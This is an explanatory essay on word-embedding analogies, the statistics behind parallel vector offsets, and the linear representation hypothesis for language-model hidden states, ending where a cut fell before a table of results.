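# Linear semantic directions in embedding spaces: from the France–Spain analogy to steering language models

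## Word vectors, offsets and the France–Spain parallelogram

Programs that process language turn each word or passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. This list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with one axis for each number, so any two words have a distance between them and a step that leads from one to the other. Some of these steps correspond to relationships in meaning. In many embedding spaces, the step from France to Paris nearly matches the step from Spain to Madrid, and similar regularities hold for gender, verb tense and plurals. Since about 2022, researchers have discussed the same idea for the inner workings of large language models as the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions, so that projecting onto a direction can read a concept and adding along it can change the concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation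 Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

### How to measure closeness

The numbers in a word vector come from text. Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, and the simplest embedding counts the words that appear near each word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use counts from Wikipedia. Counting how often *pie*, *computer* and *data* appear near each word gives *cherry* the vector (442, 2, 8), *digital* (5, 1670, 1683) and *information* (5, 3325, 3982). The vectors for *digital* and *information* plainly resemble each other.

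To put a figure on the resemblance, multiply two vectors number by number and add up the products. That sum is the dot product, and it is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. It also grows with the length of the vectors, and frequent words have long ones, because they occur near more words and do so more often. Dividing by both lengths removes this effect and leaves the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

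cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for *information* and *digital* and 0.018 for *information* and *cherry*.

A full count vector needs an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most entries are zero. Word2vec, a software package from 2013, learns much shorter vectors. One of its two algorithms, skip-gram, trains a classifier to judge whether one word occurs near another. The classifier's score for a pair of words depends on the dot product of their vectors. If *apricot* appears beside *jam* in the text, a training step therefore moves its vector towards that of *jam* and away from those of randomly drawn words, such as *Tolstoy*. After training, the classifier's learned weights serve as the embeddings, and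 the classifier itself is no longer needed. No single number in such a vector has a clear meaning, so finding relations of meaning requires comparing the positions of whole vectors.

### One parallelogram, two relations

The difference between two vectors is called an offset. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) used offsets to answer analogy questions. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a point whose nearest word is Rome. An example with three invented numbers per word is enough to show the procedure.

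| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with Paris − France + Spain |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1.0, 0.0, 0.2) | −0.63 |
| Paris | (1.1, 1.0, 0.0) | 0.05 |
| Spain | (−1.0, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.69 |
| Madrid | (−0.9, 1.0, 0.2) | 0.98 |

Paris minus France is (0.1, 1.0, −0.2). Adding that to Spain gives (−0.9, 1.1, −0.1), which is close to Madrid's vector but doesn't exactly match any word's. Its dot product with Madrid is 0.81 + 1.10 − 0.02 = 1.89, and the two vectors have lengths 1.42 and 1.36, so their cosine is 0.98. Its cosine with Spain is only 0.69.

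Spain minus France is (−2.0, 0.1, −0.1), and adding that to Paris gives (−0.9, 1.1, −0.1) again. The two results would match with any numbers, since both calculations add Paris and Spain and subtract France. The four words are the corners of a near-parallelogram, with two pairs of roughly parallel sides. One pair leads from each country to its capital (France to Paris, Spain to Madrid), and the other leads from a word for one country to the matching word for the other (France to Spain, Paris to Madrid). The answer "Madrid" fits both readings equally well, so a single correct analogy is not enough to distinguish them.

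The computed point misses Madrid by (0.0, 0.1, −0.3). The same small vector is also the mismatch between the two capital steps, and between the two country steps. How bad the mismatch looks depends on the length of the side. The country steps are about twice as long as the capital steps, so they have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, against 0.95 for the capital steps. (In one respect the invented numbers mislead. Their France and Spain point in nearly opposite directions, whereas trained embeddings tend to put European countries close together.)

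The step from a country to its capital can be tested on many more word pairs than the step from France to Spain. Suppose that each word's vector were the sum of a part for the country and a part for the role, so that Madrid was a Spain part plus a capital part. The capital step would then be the same for every country, and it could be checked against pairs from nearly two hundred countries. The France–Spain step would be the same for every role, so it should lead from *French* to *Spanish* and from *franc* to *peseta* as well as from Paris to Madrid, but there are few roles that a single word can fill.

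Those few pairs also have a mixture of differences in common, because going from France to Spain changes the language, the location and the history all at once. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as a factor that can be varied in isolation, such as a word's language without its meaning. By that definition, the step from country to capital could plausibly count as one concept, while the step from France to Spain combines several. Park and colleagues did estimate a French-to-Spanish direction, but they used words and their translations, so it captures language and not geography. An error among the word2vec examples suggests that the country part of a vector can be imprecise. Adding the offset from Japan to *sushi* to France gave *tapas*, which is the right kind of answer but from Spain.

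### From word vectors to hidden states

A static embedding, the kind that word2vec learns, gives each word one fixed vector, so *Paris* has the same vector whether it means the French capital, the town in Texas or the Trojan prince. Language models built on the transformer, the network design behind practically all current ones, also start by looking up embeddings. They split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), fetch an embedding for each, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. It depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so *Paris* has different vectors after "Helen and" and after "the mayor of".

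Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer takes a projection of the current sum as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back:

hidden state after layer L = token embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

Attention, a part of each layer, moves information from one token's hidden state to another's. In "The capital of Spain is", attention can bring information about Spain into the hidden state at *is*, which the model uses to predict the next word. Every word in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state is the word's score. Words with higher scores get higher probabilities.

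Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The sum has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. None of its axes is special, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A direction, meaning a vector without regard to its length, is therefore a better place to look for a concept than a single coordinate.

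Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, but it computes that update from the current sum with a non-linear function. A vector added at an early layer therefore also changes what every later layer contributes. People often call the residual stream linear because the updates are additive, and some infer that adding a vector of one's own should have a simple and predictable effect. A short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, disputes this inference. Adding vectors often works in practice, but this is an empirical finding that the architecture does not guarantee.

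### Three claims under the word "linear"

The word "linear" covers at least three claims about language models, which Park and colleagues label subspace, measurement and intervention. They write that it is "not clear a priori" how these relate.

According to the offset claim, which Park and colleagues call "subspace", a relation is a difference that many pairs of words share. They tested this for 27 concepts, including country to capital, using the unembedding vectors of Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta. For each concept, they averaged the offsets of all word pairs but one, then checked whether the offset of the remaining pair aligned with that average more strongly than the offsets of random word pairs did. Country to capital and every other concept passed, except the relation between a thing and its part.

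The probe claim ("measurement") is that a concept can be predicted from a hidden state with a linear formula, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A probe is such a formula with weights fitted to labelled examples, and the evidence for the claim is the probe's accuracy on examples left out of the fitting. That accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers probed a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black discs from white were right 62 to 75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

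The steering claim ("intervention") is that adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs shifts the output towards the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires an experiment that adds the vector. Park and colleagues prompted Llama-2-7B with "Long live the", for which its most likely next word was *king*. As they added more of a male-to-female vector, *queen* became the most likely next word and *king* dropped out of the top five. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) liken steering to the old word-vector analogies, but say it is "unclear precisely why" steering works.

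Evidence for one of these claims should not count as evidence for the others, as two small examples show. Suppose three countries lie on a line at 0, 2 and 4, and their capitals at 1, 3 and 5. Every capital is exactly one step from its country, so all the pairs share the same offset, but a linear probe fails because no threshold on the line separates capitals from countries. In the table of invented vectors, the second number alone separates capitals from countries. It still does if Madrid moves to (3.0, 1.0, −4.0), but the offset from Spain to Madrid then has a cosine of only 0.36 with the offset from France to Paris.

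Steering can also succeed or fail independently of the other two. A probe may read a concept with perfect accuracy from a part of the hidden state that no later layer uses, in which case changing that part has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it. A vector can also change the output without encoding any relation. For example, adding Madrid's own unembedding vector to the final hidden state raises Madrid's score by the squared length of that vector, whatever the prompt.

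Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, raise the more basic objection that an offset and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we change the units of the space so that the first number of every vector doubles, the first number of every offset doubles too, but the first weight of a probe has to halve to keep its readings the same. Anyone who adds a probe's weights to a hidden state as a steering vector has therefore assumed a choice of units, usually without mentioning it.

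Cosines depend on the same choice. If we multiply the third number of every invented vector by ten, the cosine between the computed point and Madrid falls from 0.98 to −0.02, below the cosines for Spain (0.00) and Paris (0.04). This happens because the parallelogram was only approximate and its error lay mostly along the third axis; a perfect parallelogram would have survived the stretching. We also can't justify the units by saying that training produced them, at least in a model's last layer. Park and colleagues show that applying any invertible matrix to the unembedding vectors, with a compensating change to the final hidden states, leaves every next-word probability unchanged.

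To fix this, they replace the ordinary dot product with one under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and the choice between English and French, lie at right angles. They prove that, if enough such concepts exist to span the space, the shared offset, an idealised probe and the steering vector all correspond to a single direction. This links the three claims, but the proof relies on assumptions and applies only to the final layer. Most of the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey find the clearest probes and the strongest steering in the middle layers.

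The scope of the hypothesis is also unsettled. Counterexamples such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week have already refuted the claim that every concept is a straight direction, but no counterexample could refute the weaker claim that some concepts are. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify, for each claim, the model, the place in the model, the concept, the data, and whether the claim concerns what a probe can read or what the model uses. "Do language models represent capitals linearly?" is too vague to answer, but one can check whether the country and capital names that Park and colleagues tested share an offset in the unembedding vectors of Llama-2-7B, and they approximately do.

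## Analogy tests on word embeddings and what they measure

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model that reads a text one word at a time and learns to predict the next. They noticed that the offset from *apple* to *apples* was close to the offset from *car* to *cars*, and that adding *woman* minus *man* to *king* gave a point very close to *queen*. The network had not been trained to produce these patterns.

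### The 2013 questions

They built a test to measure how often the regularity holds. Each question gives one complete pair and half of another: France is to Paris as Spain is to what? Spain, the word whose partner is missing, is called the query word. They scaled every word vector to length 1 and picked the word with the highest cosine to Paris − France + Spain. Their 8,000 questions all tested grammatical relations, such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?", and the best vectors got 39.6% of them right. Accuracy was much higher for verbs (62.2%) than for nouns (29.2%) or adjectives (23.9%). Guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would have scored close to zero.

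Mikolov and colleagues added world knowledge to analogy tests in the word2vec paper. Their 19,544 questions, now known as the Google analogy test set, cover 14 relations. Nine of the relations are grammatical. The other five are common capitals, capitals of the world, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female counterparts such as *brother* and *sister*. They listed word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions, so 68 cities with their states gave about 2,500 questions. The questions about capitals go from city to country, as in "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?"

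"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" counted only exact matches as correct, so a synonym of the right answer was an error. It also removed the three question words from the candidates before picking the nearest word. The paper mentions this step in a parenthesis, and much of the later debate is about it.

Word2vec did far better on the new questions than the recurrent network had. With the same training data and vectors of the same size, the recurrent network's vectors gave the right answer to 9% of the semantic questions and skip-gram's to 55%. The largest skip-gram model, which used 1,000 numbers per word and was trained on six billion words, reached 66.1% on the semantic questions and 65.1% on the grammatical ones.

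### Capitals and weaker relations

These averages hide large differences between relations. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, reported accuracy for each relation, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and a variant of the rule that multiplies similarities. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a harder and better balanced set of questions, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. The BATS figures below come from their best embedding made from word counts. The columns use different embeddings and rules, so relations can only be compared within a column.

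| Relation | Example | Google set, word2vec (Levy and Goldberg) | BATS, count-based (Gladkova and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 90.5% | |
| World capitals | Abuja, Nigeria | 77.6% | 77% |
| Comparatives | strong, stronger | 86.1% | 61% |
| Regular plurals | student, students | 72.2% | 71% |
| Male and female | actor, actress | 76.5% | 25% |
| City and state or county | Chicago, Illinois | 57.0% | 18% |
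| Country and language | Peru, Spanish | | 28% |
| Adjective and adverb | usual, usually | 24.3% | 18% |
| Country and currency | Algeria, dinar | 14.6% | |
| Synonyms | sofa, couch | | 16% |
| Animal and its young | cat, kitten | | 2% |

Capitals are near the top of both columns. Gladkova and colleagues point out that the two capital lists also supply 56.7% of the semantic questions in the older Google benchmark. In their tests, GloVe, another widely used static embedding, scored 80.4% on the Google benchmark but 28.5% on BATS, which covers a broader range of relations.

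Capitals do well partly because the relation is one-to-one. A shared offset moves every starting word by the same step, so two different words can never land on the same point. Chicago and Springfield are both in Illinois, and if one step led from each of them to Illinois, the two cities would need identical vectors. In the other direction, Illinois plus a fixed step can reach only one of its cities. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, reversed the questions and looked for a city given its state, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%. (Some of that drop is due to the scoring, which accepts only one city even where several would be true.)

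Excluding the question words from the possible answers also makes a question impossible to answer correctly when both pairs share the same answer. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?" The right answer is *white*, which is excluded because it appears in the question. The same problem arises when a question asks about the languages of two Spanish-speaking countries, but it can't arise with capitals, because countries don't share them.

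Even a one-to-one relation doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though. Most adjectives have exactly one adverb in *-ly*, yet accuracy on the adverb questions is low. Linzen also found that accuracy on the common capitals fell from 90% to 53% when he reversed the questions to go from country to capital, as in France to Paris. Reversing a question only changes the sign of the offset, so accuracy should be the same in both directions if parallel offsets fully explained the right answers.

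### Right answers without parallel offsets

An analogy question can be answered correctly even when the step added points the wrong way. Suppose *car* is at (10, 0) and *cars* is at (10, 1), with no other word within 25 degrees of either. The plural step from *car* to *cars* is (0, 1), but another pair gives a plural step of (0, −0.5), in the opposite direction. Adding that step to *car* gives (10, −0.5), which has a cosine of 0.999 with *car* and 0.989 with *cars*. The rule excludes *car* because it is in the question, so it returns *cars*.

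The answer was correct because *cars* was the nearest word to *car* and the added step was too small to change that. Neither fact depends on the two offsets being parallel. Linzen made this argument and measured the size of the effect using word2vec vectors and the Google questions. When he allowed the question words as answers, the rule returned the query word 93% of the time and the second word of the example pair (Paris, in the France–Spain question) 5% of the time. All other words, including the correct answers, made up at most 2% of the results.

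He also tried rules that no one would expect to work. Ignoring the example pair and returning the query word's nearest neighbour solved 70% of the plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%. The drop in accuracy when the analogies were reversed fits the same explanation. Across the 14 relations, the change in the standard rule's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change for the nearest-neighbour rule, which uses no offset.

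Plurals are an extreme case, and the offset does contribute to accuracy. The standard rule beat these baselines on every relation, and its overall accuracy of 60% was 36 percentage points higher than the nearest-neighbour rule's.

Rogers and colleagues repeated the exercise on BATS with what they call the "honest" version of the rule, which keeps the question words as possible answers. GloVe's accuracy fell from 26.1% to 6.0%. It fell from 59.5% to 10.5% for inflections such as plurals and past tenses, and from 26.3% to 10.8% for encyclopaedic relations, the group that includes capitals. They then sorted the questions by the cosine similarity between the query word and the right answer. With the question words excluded as usual, accuracy was 1.3% where the similarity was below 0.1 and 85.5% where it was between 0.8 and 0.9.

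This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because closeness and a clean offset may well occur together. If Paris and France differ mainly in that one is the capital of the other, they should also be close together. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the query fixed. They combined *marry* with ten example pairs, such as *tell* and *retell* or *discover* and *rediscover*, each of which should have led to *remarry*. Only *apply* and *reapply* did. The others gave *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*, usually with *remarry* scoring only slightly lower. Since the distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, the ten offsets must differ from one another.

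Excluding the question words also affects analogies used as evidence of social bias. Researchers have used analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" to show that embeddings absorb stereotypes from text. But the standard rule can't answer "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with *doctor*, even if that is the nearest word. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that the way people implemented and used analogies exaggerated some of these biases and perhaps hid others.

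### Long offsets with weak agreement

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that typical offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. This contradicts Rogers and colleagues, who had inferred that offsets are usually too small to move the query word far, because the analogy test fails when query words are allowed as answers. Two words that far apart would look unrelated in a flat drawing, but in 300 dimensions they can still be among each other's nearest neighbours because most other words are further away.

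So why does the query word keep winning? A little algebra answers this for vectors of length 1. The computed point, Paris − France + Spain, has a higher cosine with Madrid than with Spain only if

(Paris − France) · (Madrid − Spain) > 1 − cos(Spain, Madrid)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of Madrid − Spain, so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues examined, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was 0.295 for inflections and 0.198 for encyclopaedic relations. The offsets are long enough to reach the answer, but their directions aren't similar enough.

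An average cosine of 0.2 still indicates some shared direction, since offsets between randomly chosen words averaged 0.000. A relation that fails the honest test may still have a direction, because the test sets a rather demanding threshold.

### Other ways to find the answer

Some of the failures are the fault of the rule and not of the embedding. Before Linzen's note, Levy and Goldberg had shown that, for vectors of length 1, the standard rule always picks the word x that maximises

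cos(x, Spain) + cos(x, Paris) − cos(x, France)

In other words, the search is for a word similar to Spain and to Paris and unlike France.

A sum like this lets one large term drown out the others. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the rule returned Mosul. The figures for their count-based vectors show why:

| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Sum | Product rule |
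|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, since Iraq and England are both countries, but both words' similarities to England are much smaller than their similarities to Baghdad. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied the two similarities that should be high and divided by the one that should be low (plus 0.001, to avoid dividing by zero). With multiplication, the ratio between similarities matters, and England's similarity to Iraq is more than one and a half times its similarity to Mosul, so Iraq now scores higher than Mosul.

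The change raised word2vec's accuracy on the Google questions from 62.7% to 66.7%. It raised accuracy from 45.1% to 68.2% for vectors made of plain co-occurrence statistics, with one entry for each context word. The regularity is therefore present in the statistics of text before any neural network compresses them, and the mathematical explanations of parallel offsets start from this fact. However, the new rule does little to address the nearest-neighbour criticism. In the BATS experiments of Rogers and colleagues, it scored 26.7%, against 26.1% for the standard rule, and fell to 15.0% when the question words were allowed as answers. It also depended as heavily as the standard rule on the answer being close to the query.

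Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, blamed errors on the reliance on a single example pair. Any one pair has its own peculiarities. For example, *queen* is also a rock band, so *queen* minus *king* contains more than gender. In one error they list, "*lion* is to *pride* as *bird* is to what?" produced *ambition* instead of *flock*. Their simplest remedy is to average the offset over all the known pairs of a relation and add the average to the query word. They thought no one had explored this, but the word2vec paper by Mikolov and colleagues had already reported a gain of about ten points from averaging ten examples.

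Their other method replaces the offset with a classifier trained to recognise the kind of word wanted, such as capital cities. It multiplies the classifier's probability for each candidate by the candidate's cosine similarity to the query word. The question "France is to what as Japan is to Tokyo?" becomes "Which word is the same kind of word as Tokyo and is closest to France?"

| BATS relations, skip-gram vectors | One offset | Average offset | Classifier and closeness |
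|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections (*follow*, *followed*) | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Word formation (*create*, *recreate*) | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Encyclopaedic (Athens, Greece) | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Lexicographic (*sofa*, *couch*) | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The jump in word formation is large enough to show their main point, that a relation can be recovered from an embedding even when the offset rule misses it. Allowing the question words as answers barely changes the classifier method's results. Rogers and colleagues measured 44.7% with them and 44.3% without.

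But neither improvement is evidence for parallel offsets. The classifier method would work just as well if the direction from country to capital were different for every pair, provided that capitals were recognisable as a class and each was fairly close to its own country. Its success supports a different claim, about what a probe can read from the embeddings.

A less obvious weakness of the average offset is that it doesn't depend on which capital is paired with which country. It equals the mean of the capital vectors minus the mean of the country vectors, so pairing France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris wouldn't change it. If adding the offset to France gives Paris rather than Tokyo, the choice between them must depend on France's own vector.

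### Testing whether the pairing matters

Fournier and colleagues built their measures around this distinction. If all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the arrows from countries to capitals will all point roughly the same way, even mismatched ones such as France to London and China to Ottawa. We can say that an embedding encodes which capital belongs to which country only if the arrows between true pairs are more nearly parallel than those between mismatched pairs.

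Correct pairs would pass this test if each vector were the sum of a country part and a role part, because the step from country to capital would be the same for all of them. The step for a wrong pair, such as Spain and Paris, would also include the difference between France and Spain, which varies from pair to pair.

The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. The pairing consistency score compares those cosines with the ones obtained from 50 random shuffles of the partners. It is the chance that a cosine drawn at random from the true offsets is higher than one drawn from the shuffled offsets. A score of 1 means that a threshold on the cosine would separate true from shuffled perfectly, and 0.5 means no separation.

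| Relations in BATS, word2vec vectors | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopaedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflections, the step from *follow* to *followed* clearly resembles the step from *walk* to *walked* more than it resembles a step from *walk* to another verb's past tense. For encyclopaedic relations, nearly all of the agreement in direction remains when the pairs are shuffled. Starting words from one relation joined at random to end words from another had an even higher concentration, 0.260. Correct pairing has only a small effect, with a score of 0.559 against a chance level of 0.5, though GloVe scores higher at 0.623.

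This is a stricter control than most work on directions has used. Park and colleagues, for instance, tested Llama-2-7B by comparing a concept's offsets with those of random word pairs. Countries and capitals would pass that comparison just by forming two separate clusters.

Choosing answers by direction alone works poorly on analogy questions. Levy and Goldberg tested a rule that picks the word whose offset from the query is most nearly parallel to the example offset, however far away that word is. With this rule, word2vec's accuracy on the Google questions fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. Many feminine words lie in roughly the right direction from *king*, but few of them are royal. The direction-only rule did better than the standard one, 44.8% to 38.5%, on a separate task that involved ranking a given set of word pairs that were already related.

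### What remains of the capital relation

Capitals remain one of the best cases among the semantic relations. In BATS, the count-based embeddings of Gladkova and colleagues solved 69% to 79% of the capital questions, depending on how many surrounding words counted as context. Accuracy on the reversed questions was 53%, still far above what chance or a general tendency to return some capital could achieve. The offset also helps, since the standard rule did better than Linzen's baselines on capitals, as it did on everything else, but how much it helps varies with the embedding. With a wide context window, adding Greece to Oslo without subtracting Athens was enough to get much of the accuracy on common capitals.

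The shuffling results suggest that the France–Paris arrow reflects a common step from the region of countries to the region of capitals, and that each capital lies close enough to its own country for the nearest-neighbour search to find it. It is less certain whether the individual arrows are also more parallel than mismatched ones, because the encyclopaedic score of 0.559 is an average over ten relations, including animal sounds and the colours of things. The score for capitals alone could plausibly be well above that.

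The parallelogram may still describe what makes an analogy good. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) used 123,454 analogies to adjust GloVe's space so that related pairs would form better parallelograms. The adjusted space predicted people's and language models' completions more accurately than the original did. This supports the parallelogram as a theory of analogy, but it also implies that GloVe's original offsets could be improved. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the hidden states of language models.

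A correct answer on a nearest-neighbour test shows that the right word is closer to the computed point than any other permitted word. To attribute the answer to the offset, researchers also need to run the test without the offset, in reverse, and with the words' partners shuffled. The 2025 survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* still lists the dependence on closeness and the exclusion of question words among the method's known problems.

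A wrong answer is even harder to interpret, and so is a ranking of embeddings by their scores. Of the three word2vec spaces that Linzen compared, the least accurate one beat the baselines by the most, so it had the best evidence of consistent offsets. Fournier and colleagues found a clearer example in Numberbatch, an embedding that combines text with a graph of general knowledge. Its accuracy on the encyclopaedic questions in BATS was only 5.6%, against 28.1% for GloVe, but its pairing consistency on those relations was 0.674, the highest of the six embeddings tested.

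## Why text statistics produce parallel offsets

With a suitable rule, vectors made of plain co-occurrence statistics solve analogies about as well as word2vec's vectors do, so an explanation of parallel offsets should start with those statistics. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would give:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

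Here p(x, y) is the probability that two neighbouring words in the text are x and y, and p(x) and p(y) are the words' overall frequencies. If *Paris* occurs near *France* eight times as often as it would by chance, their PMI is log 8, or 2.08. A PMI of 0 means two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often than that. A word's PMI values with every word in the vocabulary form its PMI row.

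### From word2vec to ratios

Word2vec never computes PMI, but its training leads there. Suppose that skip-gram's classifier gets k random pairs of words for each real pair of neighbours. The pair (x, y) then turns up among the real pairs in proportion to p(x, y) and among the random ones in proportion to k p(x) p(y). The best score for the pair is the logarithm of the ratio between these two, which is PMI(x, y) − log k. This score is the dot product of x's word vector and a separate context vector for y, so perfect training would give

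word vector of x · context vector of y = PMI(x, y) − log k

Levy and Goldberg proved this in another 2014 paper, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Factorising a matrix means writing it as a product of smaller matrices, here a table of word vectors and a table of context vectors.

Short vectors can't satisfy the equation exactly, because a vocabulary of 70,000 words has almost five billion PMI values, too many for 300 numbers per word to reproduce. The approximation with the smallest squared error keeps only the leading eigenvectors of the PMI matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern that gives every word a positive or negative value, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix the pattern accounts for. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues build embeddings this way in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). A word's vector lists its values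 in the strongest patterns, each multiplied by the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue.

Word2vec only approximates this. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) trained it with settings that bring it as close as possible to plain factorisation, then compared each word's vector with one computed from the word's PMI values. The correlation averaged 0.64 over the ten thousand most common words, and *king* had one of the highest, at 0.825.

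Offsets are easier to interpret than the vectors themselves. The term log k is the same in every entry, so it cancels when we subtract one word's row from another's, and so does the frequency of the context word. What remains in Paris − France, for each context word w, is

PMI(Paris, w) − PMI(France, w) = log [ p(w | Paris) / p(w | France) ]

where p(w | Paris) is the probability of finding w near *Paris*. The entry is positive for words that are more common around *Paris* (*mayor*, perhaps) and negative for words that are more common around *France*. France, Paris, Spain and Madrid form an exact parallelogram if these ratios equal the corresponding ratios for Madrid and Spain, for every word in the vocabulary. Pennington, Socher and Manning, who designed GloVe, suggested this condition in 2014. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved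 that it is both necessary and sufficient for word2vec-type vectors that reproduce the PMI matrix exactly.

The ratios can't all match exactly. *Prado*, for example, should be far more common around *Madrid* than around *Spain*, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for *Paris* and *France*. An explanation has to show why the ratios roughly agree and why the disagreements seem to matter so little.

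### Averaging out the noise

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, took the rough agreement for granted and tried to explain why the errors do so little harm. In their model, the topic of a text is a point that drifts slowly through a space, and each word has a fixed vector in the same space. The probability of a word grows exponentially with the dot product of its vector and the current topic:

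p(word | topic) ∝ exp(topic · word vector)

Neighbouring words share nearly the same topic, so words whose vectors point in similar directions tend to occur together. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, averaging over the possible topics makes the PMI of two words roughly proportional to the dot product of their vectors. The model also implies that frequent words have long vectors. In the embeddings that Arora and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the correlation between squared vector length and log frequency was 0.75.

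The approximation is rough. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI, the average error was 17%. An analogy question combines six dot products, and the right answer typically beats the runner-up by less than the errors. They explain why the arithmetic can still work by comparing it to a regression, which can find an accurate line through scattered points. The offset Paris − France consists of only a few hundred numbers, but it has to fit tens of thousands of ratios, one for each context word, and errors unrelated to the word vectors mostly average out. According to their theorem, the relative error shrinks to roughly √(d/n) of its original size, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of words. With 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, about 7% of the error would remain. This would also explain why vectors with fewer dimensions often do better on analogies.

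Most of the criticism concerns the assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, note that the model uses the same vector for a word and for its role as context. That is possible only if the PMI matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and for typical texts it has some. Korchinski and colleagues object that an even spread would make the leading eigenvalues equal, while those measured on Wikipedia vary widely. Arora and colleagues checked how evenly their vectors were spread and found the spread in the narrowest direction to be about a third of the average. They considered this even enough, but for one version of word2vec the figure was a tenth. They also assumed that the ratios roughly match, without explaining why.

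### A condition on the counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided assumptions about how the vectors spread and worked out what a parallelogram requires of the counts. In their theory, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as the sum PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) rises. They call this sum the co-occurrence shifted PMI. Since opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, France–Paris must have the same shifted PMI as Spain–Madrid, and France–Spain the same as Paris–Madrid. The four words must also lie in one plane. (Four points in a plane with equal opposite sides can also form a bow tie, so strictly speaking these conditions are necessary but not sufficient.)

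The derivation assumes that the vectors reproduce the statistics exactly, that every word is equally likely to occur near itself, and that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors. None of this holds exactly, but the condition can still be compared with accuracy on the Google analogy questions:

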